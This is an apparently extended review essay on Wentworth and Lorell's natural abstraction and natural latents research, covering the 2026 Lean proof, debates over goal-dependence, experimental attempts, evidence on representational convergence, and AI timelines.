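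A coin of unknown bias like Carol's, tossed in two batches of 200, shows why this is hard. In the discussion of the bounty, a reader suggested using the coin's exact bias as the stochastic latent and whether the bias is above or below 50% as the deterministic one. The two counts of heads share about 2.7 bits. Either count is enough to tell whether the bias is above or below 50%, with only about 0.09 bits of uncertainty left. But knowing the answer leaves about 1.9 of the shared bits unexplained, so it is a poor mediator. Rounding the bias more finely would explain more of the shared information but make the rounded value harder to determine from a single count. The conjecture was that some deterministic latent always meets both requirements well enough.

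In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof after four months of work. They first replaced the latent with a version redrawn from one part alone, which makes that part's stochastic redundancy condition hold exactly. Next they considered latents that can't be improved on one condition without getting worse on another. They showed that any two values of such a latent can be merged without making any condition worse if both are compatible with the same observation. Merging all such values leaves a label that one part determines exactly and the other determines approximately. By their account, the resulting errors are at most about nine times the original ones. They wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they expected the theorem to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents.

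Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty but set out to improve the bound instead. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it. The flaw was in the argument that redrawing the latent keeps small errors small, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it. The translation theorem was unaffected because it assumes deterministic latents.

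Harwood and Gillen kept working on the conjecture. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports one of their partial results, that any label computed from both parts has redundancy errors no larger than H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). If the two parts nearly determine each other, any such label is therefore nearly redundant. The difficult cases are those where each part has a lot of its own noise.

A complete proof came on 11 August 2026, in Lorell's *Redux*. Lorell had spent about a month using language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. For any two variables with finitely many values, there is a label Γ, computed from them, such that for every latent Λ:

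I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)]

The left side adds up the deterministic errors of Γ, and the right side adds up the stochastic errors of Λ. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof also covered the Lean version.

The size of C matters in practice. With C = 1771, a stochastic latent whose errors total 0.001 bits guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with error of at most 1.8 bits, which is no help if the concept carries a single bit. Contributors using AI systems soon reduced C to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to about 0.1 bits. Another contributor showed that C can't be lower than 1.948, slightly above the 1.838 that Lorell's numerical tests had suggested. A version of the result now covers any number of variables, though its bound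 depends on how many there are.

One reader of *Redux* wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and the redundancy errors grow only by a constant factor. An AI system, Claude Opus 5, found a counterexample. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. It mediates slightly better than a latent that is always blank, and its redundancy errors total only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that mediates at least as well can't always be blank, and any other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. Reducing the 1% makes this ratio arbitrarily large. The theorem for the sum of the errors still holds because it allows the deterministic latent to mediate slightly worse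 than the stochastic one.

The conjecture is true in the form Lorell proved, but the proof has given little insight so far. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, calling it unfit "for even impolite human company", and hoped that a simpler proof would give some. The reader who asked for the stronger version enjoyed the problem but doubted it was particularly important to the wider agenda.

### Whether concepts depend on goals

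Even a complete theory of natural latents would not settle whether minds with different aims use them. Soares shared Wentworth's hope that ordinary concepts resemble energy in the gas. But he expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include an enormous number of other natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind notices would then depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives.

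*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) goes further and attributes almost all convergence to similarities between the minds themselves. In its main example, two programs play a game on a board of 36 black or white pixels, with the same view of the board, the same moves and the same memory limit. The first scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, so it should develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half". The second scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central 4-by-4 square, so it should develop "rim" and "centre". Honeybees likewise have a concept for the dance that signals nectar at a certain distance, while people needed years of study to understand it.

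In reply, Wentworth agreed that minds need mostly the same environment if we are to expect them to converge. He did not think they need similar senses, provided they are capable enough. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as technology advanced. He held firmly that capable minds should converge even if their goals differ, and said that a failure to do so would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He added that the goals have to reward general-purpose abilities and the mind has to acquire them. A narrow agent will typically use only some of the natural abstractions available. A very powerful one could in principle do without them by simulating everything in detail, but this would take exponentially more resources.

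The pixel game rewards no general ability, so by this standard it isn't a counterexample. Wentworth's mathematics leads to the same conclusion. The board starts in a random configuration, and if each pixel is an independent coin flip, no part of it carries information about another. There is no redundant information, so "top half" is a useful category but not a natural abstraction. Another commenter proposed putting both programs on one board, where each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. That would make the categories natural, but only because the programs' goals had become part of the environment.

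The essay describes the explanation as helpful but calls it puzzling that defenders readily agreed that many systems fail to converge and didn't count this against the hypothesis. Wentworth's answer makes the claim clearer but harder to test, since a disagreement between two narrow systems doesn't refute it. He still made one prediction about weaker agents, that their concepts should come from a discrete set rather than a continuous range. Alex Altair, another researcher, suggested directly measuring how much an agent's concepts depend on its goals. Under this proposal, small changes in goals should barely affect the concepts, and only extremely different goals should produce very different ones. The essay cites no theorem to this effect.

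### How far the claims outrun the mathematics

Soares also thought that Wentworth read too much into technical results. For example, Wentworth had said that markets were a better model of intelligence than single agents because markets pass up certain gains. If someone offers a deal that costs Alice $1 and gains Bob $3, and then offers the reverse, Alice blocks the first deal and Bob the second, though accepting both would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares answered that two sensible traders would take both deals and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract before they knew whom each deal would favour. Soares needed several attempts to explain this, but Wentworth changed his mind as soon as he understood.

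Soares suspected similar problems in the work on abstraction, though he admitted that he had not understood all of it. He considered a charitable reading, in which Wentworth had some beliefs and, separately, some suggestive theorems that were not meant to persuade anyone else, but Wentworth rejected this reading after seeing a draft. Soares asked him to be more careful about implying that theorems supported his broader statements, but was still, on balance, enthusiastic about the research directions. Jenner later wrote that he and Wentworth had seemed to disagree very little in the comments, but that Wentworth's writing was still "wildly more optimistic" than his own view.

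Some concepts also seem to fall outside the theory. A reader of the 2023 review asked where the number three fits. A rug, a sweater and a water bottle on the floor make three objects, but you can't tell how many there are by examining just one, whereas you can tell the gear's speed from a patch of its metal. Comparing many different groups of three might recover the concept, but a mind can group almost any three unrelated things. Chan, Lang and Jenner had a similar concern about "agency" and "modularity", which they thought were closer to mathematical ideas than to physical objects like trees. They advised anyone trying to define such terms to study mathematical abstraction in its own right. Yet when a commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* wanted an example of an indisputable natural abstraction, the first one offered was the counting numbers.

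## Attempts to apply the theory, and the dispute over how to test it

Wentworth has always called the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and he developed much of the mathematics to make experiments possible. Since 2021, he and a few collaborators have tried to apply the theory to random networks, a cellular automaton, image generators and fluids. The first and simplest attempt is still the clearest success.

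### The 2021 plan

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (April 2021), Wentworth proposed an experiment for each of the hypothesis's three parts. To test abstractability, he would simulate a system in fine detail and check whether the information one region carries about distant ones fits into a few numbers. To test human-compatibility, he would see whether people recognise those numbers. To test convergence, he would train learning systems on a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, then look for those abstractions inside the trained systems.

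The obstacle was computation. To work out what one patch of a wooden chair reveals about a distant patch, a program has to average over every possible state of the wood between them. If each patch has ten possible states, 20 patches have 10²⁰ joint states.

Wentworth therefore began with linear systems, where the calculation is easy. For *Computing Natural Abstractions*, he built a random network of 50,000 variables spread over a flat surface and linked only to their neighbours. Each variable was a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise, which roughly describes a solid object whose parts pull on one another while heat jostles them. He picked two distant neighbourhoods, X with 109 variables and Y with 129, and computed the matrix of covariances between them, which records how strongly each variable in X varies with each one in Y. A standard technique splits such a matrix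 into separate channels:

Σ_XY = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The number of channels with a nonzero strength σ is the number of variables needed to summarise everything X reveals about Y. The strengths were about 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001, and kept falling. Wentworth judged that probably three channels, and at most seven, were real, and that the rest came from rounding errors. When he replaced Y with a different distant neighbourhood, he again found about three, and the two strongest summary variables for X were almost the same as before, with correlations of around 0.996. Enlarging X increased the number of variables on its boundary but not the number in the summary.

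So a system with local links and noise can have small summaries that stay much the same from different vantage points. Wentworth had made the links strong enough that noise didn't erase everything, but weak enough that the whole network didn't move together. On another kind of random network, where any two variables are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and matched less reliably. The experiment didn't address the other two parts of the claim, because the network contained nothing people have a concept for and no learning system was involved.

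He hoped to extend the method by treating more realistic systems as approximately linear within small regions, but this failed because of chaos. A chaotic system eventually returns very close to its starting state after a long excursion, and a calculation confined to a small region misses the excursion. He went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing", which led to the telephone theorem in August 2021. The theorem made him hopeful again, because finding a quantity that is equal in two places means solving equations, which is much easier than averaging over everything in between. In his September update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he felt "very close" to a program that could take in a simulation and output its abstractions. That December, in *The Plan*, he expected to have algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which engineers would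 apply them to neural networks, but by his own account this basically didn't happen.

### From the Game of Life to image editing

In 2022, Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The game seems a good test because people easily pick out objects in it, such as the glider, a five-cell pattern that travels across the grid. The attempts "basically did not work". Wentworth didn't write them up at the time, which makes it hard to tell whether the algorithm or the theory was at fault.

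He reported better results from a small image generator trained on handwritten digits, where computing "local" abstractions "worked quite well". He later explained that his standard had been low, since he had wanted to "move any stuff in any natural way at all", not to control a particular object.

Natural latents, which tolerate small errors, encouraged Wentworth to try something more ambitious. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a conversation prompted by a grant application, he said that almost nobody had usefully built on his technical work and that fewer than half a dozen people had usefully identified problems in it. He hoped to get better feedback from products than from other people's comments.

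Wentworth and Lorell chose an image editor as their product. Distant parts of a generated picture should be roughly independent once certain variables inside the generator are known. If those variables are natural latents, adjusting one should change something a person would recognise, such as the position of one person's head. They worked on the editor for three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024, trying the easiest and crudest options first. It did not work very well, and they learned little from it, although Wentworth had expected to learn something even from a failure. Both came to regard the project as "a pretty major mistake". He judged it about as successful as the 2022 digits experiment, though they had aimed much higher this time.

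They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. To simulate a fluid at several scales, a person normally has to decide which averages matter at each scale and program them by hand. Software that found the right averages by itself could make simulations more accurate or greatly reduce the computation they need. By the end of 2024, the project had produced nothing notable. Several weeks is a short trial, but fluids should suit the theory unusually well, since physicists already know which quantities are locally conserved and could check a program's answers against them.

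Wentworth and Lorell then began another project with an image generator, but *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) reports no result from it. By then their main focus had moved from natural latents to finding what Wentworth calls the next "foothold". That foothold might come from the "mind-first" approach of inferring the structure of the world from how trained networks store it, ideally without knowing in advance what to look for.

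Wentworth expects this to require something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible parameter settings. A reader objected that the basic version of that theory describes a learner that considers every setting, whereas real training moves in small steps. The reader roughly estimated that if a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, training needs about e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c is a constant. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, it needs only about e^(50c). If this is right, a network could miss a natural abstraction because small steps don't lead to it, and two networks that take different paths through training could end up with different concepts.

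The agenda's clearest result from 2026 is Lorell's computer-checked proof about stochastic and deterministic natural latents, which didn't involve a physical system or a trained network.

### Whether to experiment sooner

Chan, Lang and Jenner were already worried about the lack of experiments in 2023. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon, but nearly two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. The reviewers thought ordinary interpretability research was making progress on whether networks learn similar concepts, and they were unsure that the theory had brought a decisive test any closer.

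The reviewers also objected to the informal style of the proofs and to the expectation that someone else would tidy them up. They were the first to fully formalise Wentworth's telephone theorem and his work on exponential families, about a year and a half after these became public. They did not object to dividing the labour, but it only works if people take on the other tasks.

Wentworth replied that he runs experiments when they give him information about the right answer. He said he already had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the details he was still unsure of, it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. He also thought that formalising an idea too early can fix the wrong version in place, and that academic incentives push people to prioritise making work defensible over finding the truth quickly. Jenner agreed about the incentives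 but thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster. He also warned that people can think about important problems for years without producing anything usable.

This reply makes more sense for the early years than for the later ones. Wentworth chose to work on an image editor that moves one person's head because it had an obvious standard of success and would give him feedback. But he learned little, because the attempt combined an untested theory with the crudest available methods, and either could have caused it to fail.

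Wentworth also says that abstraction can be studied in ordinary physical systems, without building anything. For example, he asks why nearly every technical diagram, from circuits to project plans, consists of boxes joined by lines, and whether this format suits all high-level descriptions. A reader of the 2025 update suggested that people only draw what they can follow. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would need too many arrows to follow, although a simulation of the molecules gives the right answer. If so, the popularity of these diagrams reflects the limits of human minds more than the structure of the world. Checks like this take little effort and can expose a bad idea early, but they don't show that the theory can be used to find an abstraction that nobody has specified in advance.

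Another reader thought Wentworth was still generalising too quickly, and compared him to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few examples to a general theory. This reader, who had spent several months studying language, thought the theory did not distinguish particular objects, such as one tree, from categories, such as trees in general. The reader recommended studying individual words in detail before looking for a formula that covers them all.

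### Images or text

Most interpretability researchers now study language models. Wentworth calls this a mistake and thinks they should mostly work on image networks. If researchers find a pattern in how a language model relates the words "human" and "dog", they then have to work out what the pattern implies about physical humans and dogs, which is a hard problem in itself. A network trained on photographs has to build its concepts from pixels, so a relationship between the parts of a picture that show a human and a dog is more direct evidence of where humans and dogs tend to be.

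His critics replied that pixels are messy too. A photograph is a grid of colours that depends on the camera angle and the lighting, while the word "chair" already refers to something people care about. For Wentworth, the step from pixels to "chair" is the main thing to explain, and a language model gets it ready-made from the people who wrote the text. Another commenter argued that the choice between text and images matters little for most current research, because it asks general questions, such as when networks become modular, and the answers should be much the same for both.

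Image networks are a more natural place to study how concepts arise from physical detail, but language models are equally good for studying how networks learn. No results yet show that the agenda's own choice of network helps. A commenter on *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda* wanted any sign that the theory could identify the concepts in a real AI system, and noted that other researchers had already found concepts such as "truth-telling" and "Arabic" in language models.

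### Evidence that networks converge

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from outside the agenda. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their designs, goals and kinds of data differ. Shallow Review's *Natural Abstractions* entry counts the paper among the agenda's outputs, although Wentworth did not co-write it.

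Much of the evidence for this hypothesis comes from measuring neighbour overlap. For example, researchers can give an image network 1,000 photographs and a language model their captions, then list the ten items whose representations are most similar to that of a given item in each model. If three of the ten match, the overlap for that item is 30%, compared with about 1% by chance. This overlap tends to rise as models become more capable. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two possible reasons: training may favour simple solutions, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The second resembles Wentworth's expectation that general-purpose minds will converge more than narrow ones.

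Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures just because they are larger. For instance, if researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, they have 100 chances of a high score with two ten-layer networks and 1,600 with two 40-layer networks. To correct for size, Gröger and colleagues scrambled which items corresponded and checked how far the real scores exceeded the scrambled ones. After this correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

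Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenged this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They showed that adjusting a best-of-all-layers score can itself make the overall convergence disappear, so they consider the question open. They also argue that neighbour overlap is a weak criterion for the strong claim Huh and colleagues made. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

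Wentworth's claim depends on why the networks' representations are similar. *An Ontology of Representations* attributes the similarity to shared training data and built-in preferences for certain solutions, not to objective structure that any mind would find. An example from Wentworth's grant conversation shows how hard these explanations are to separate. A social security number carved into two oak trees would remain a curiosity, but Wentworth agreed that if it were carved into enough oaks, it would become part of the natural concept of an oak. Similarly, networks trained on similar pictures and text could converge on anything common in the data, including human habits of naming and photographing things.

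Even convergence caused by the world itself wouldn't confirm the theory of natural latents. Similarity scores compare the internal layouts of two networks, while Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent by its relation to separate parts of the world. Two networks that memorised every pixel of every photograph would match perfectly. But the full list of pixels isn't a natural latent over the left and right halves of a picture, because nobody can deduce every detail of one half from the other. Two networks can also contain the same natural latent and score low. One might store only a gear's rotation speed, while the other also stores the jitter of a thousand atoms, which could dominate the comparison.

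A direct test would take a candidate variable inside a network and measure its mediation and redundancy errors over two parts of the environment. Small errors for recognisable concepts in several different networks would be much stronger evidence than any similarity score.

### Interpretability without the theory

In December 2022, Wentworth gave a 40% chance that alignment research would converge within one to two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He thought this would require a mathematical account of the structures that networks represent, and that translating a network's internals into ordinary sentences without such structure would be "approximately-useless".

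Four years later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's researchers were shifting from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, as Wentworth would have expected of a field without a theory of what networks represent. But translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on such tools. This counts against Wentworth's claim that such translations are nearly useless, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

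Other interpretability researchers have taken up questions close to Wentworth's. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that understanding how a model divides up the world would greatly help people understand the algorithms it runs. It approaches this through the geometry of the model's internal representations rather than through conditions like mediation and redundancy.

### The time available

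In December 2021, Wentworth gave his plan a better than 50% chance of working in time. His median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 15 years, and he expected alignment research to have a workable set of questions and tools within about five years. By the end of 2024 he was more pessimistic. He had largely given up on the wider field reaching that point soon, and he put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%", though this estimate doesn't measure quite the same thing as the earlier one.

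Wentworth and Lorell estimated in 2024 that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Wentworth thought such an increase plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He expected an experimental feedback loop to help, but attempts to build one had taken months and produced little.

He also had to guess how much time was left. OpenAI had recently introduced o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length before answering. Wentworth's tentative best guess was that excitement about them was "very overblown". If so, he expected about ten more years and probably a slump in AI within a year or so. If not, AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help in two to three years.

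The slump in capabilities did not happen. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models still do much of their research under human supervision, so the self-improvement Wentworth described has not clearly arrived. But his shorter timeline now looks much closer to what has happened than his longer one.

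In that scenario, he had expected to hand much of the alignment research to AI and to be limited mainly by people's own understanding. Lorell's proof fits this description: language models helped settle a conjecture that the two men had failed to resolve a year earlier, but the proof gave them little insight. AI systems are also still poor judges of which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) found that the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time when choosing between two safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.
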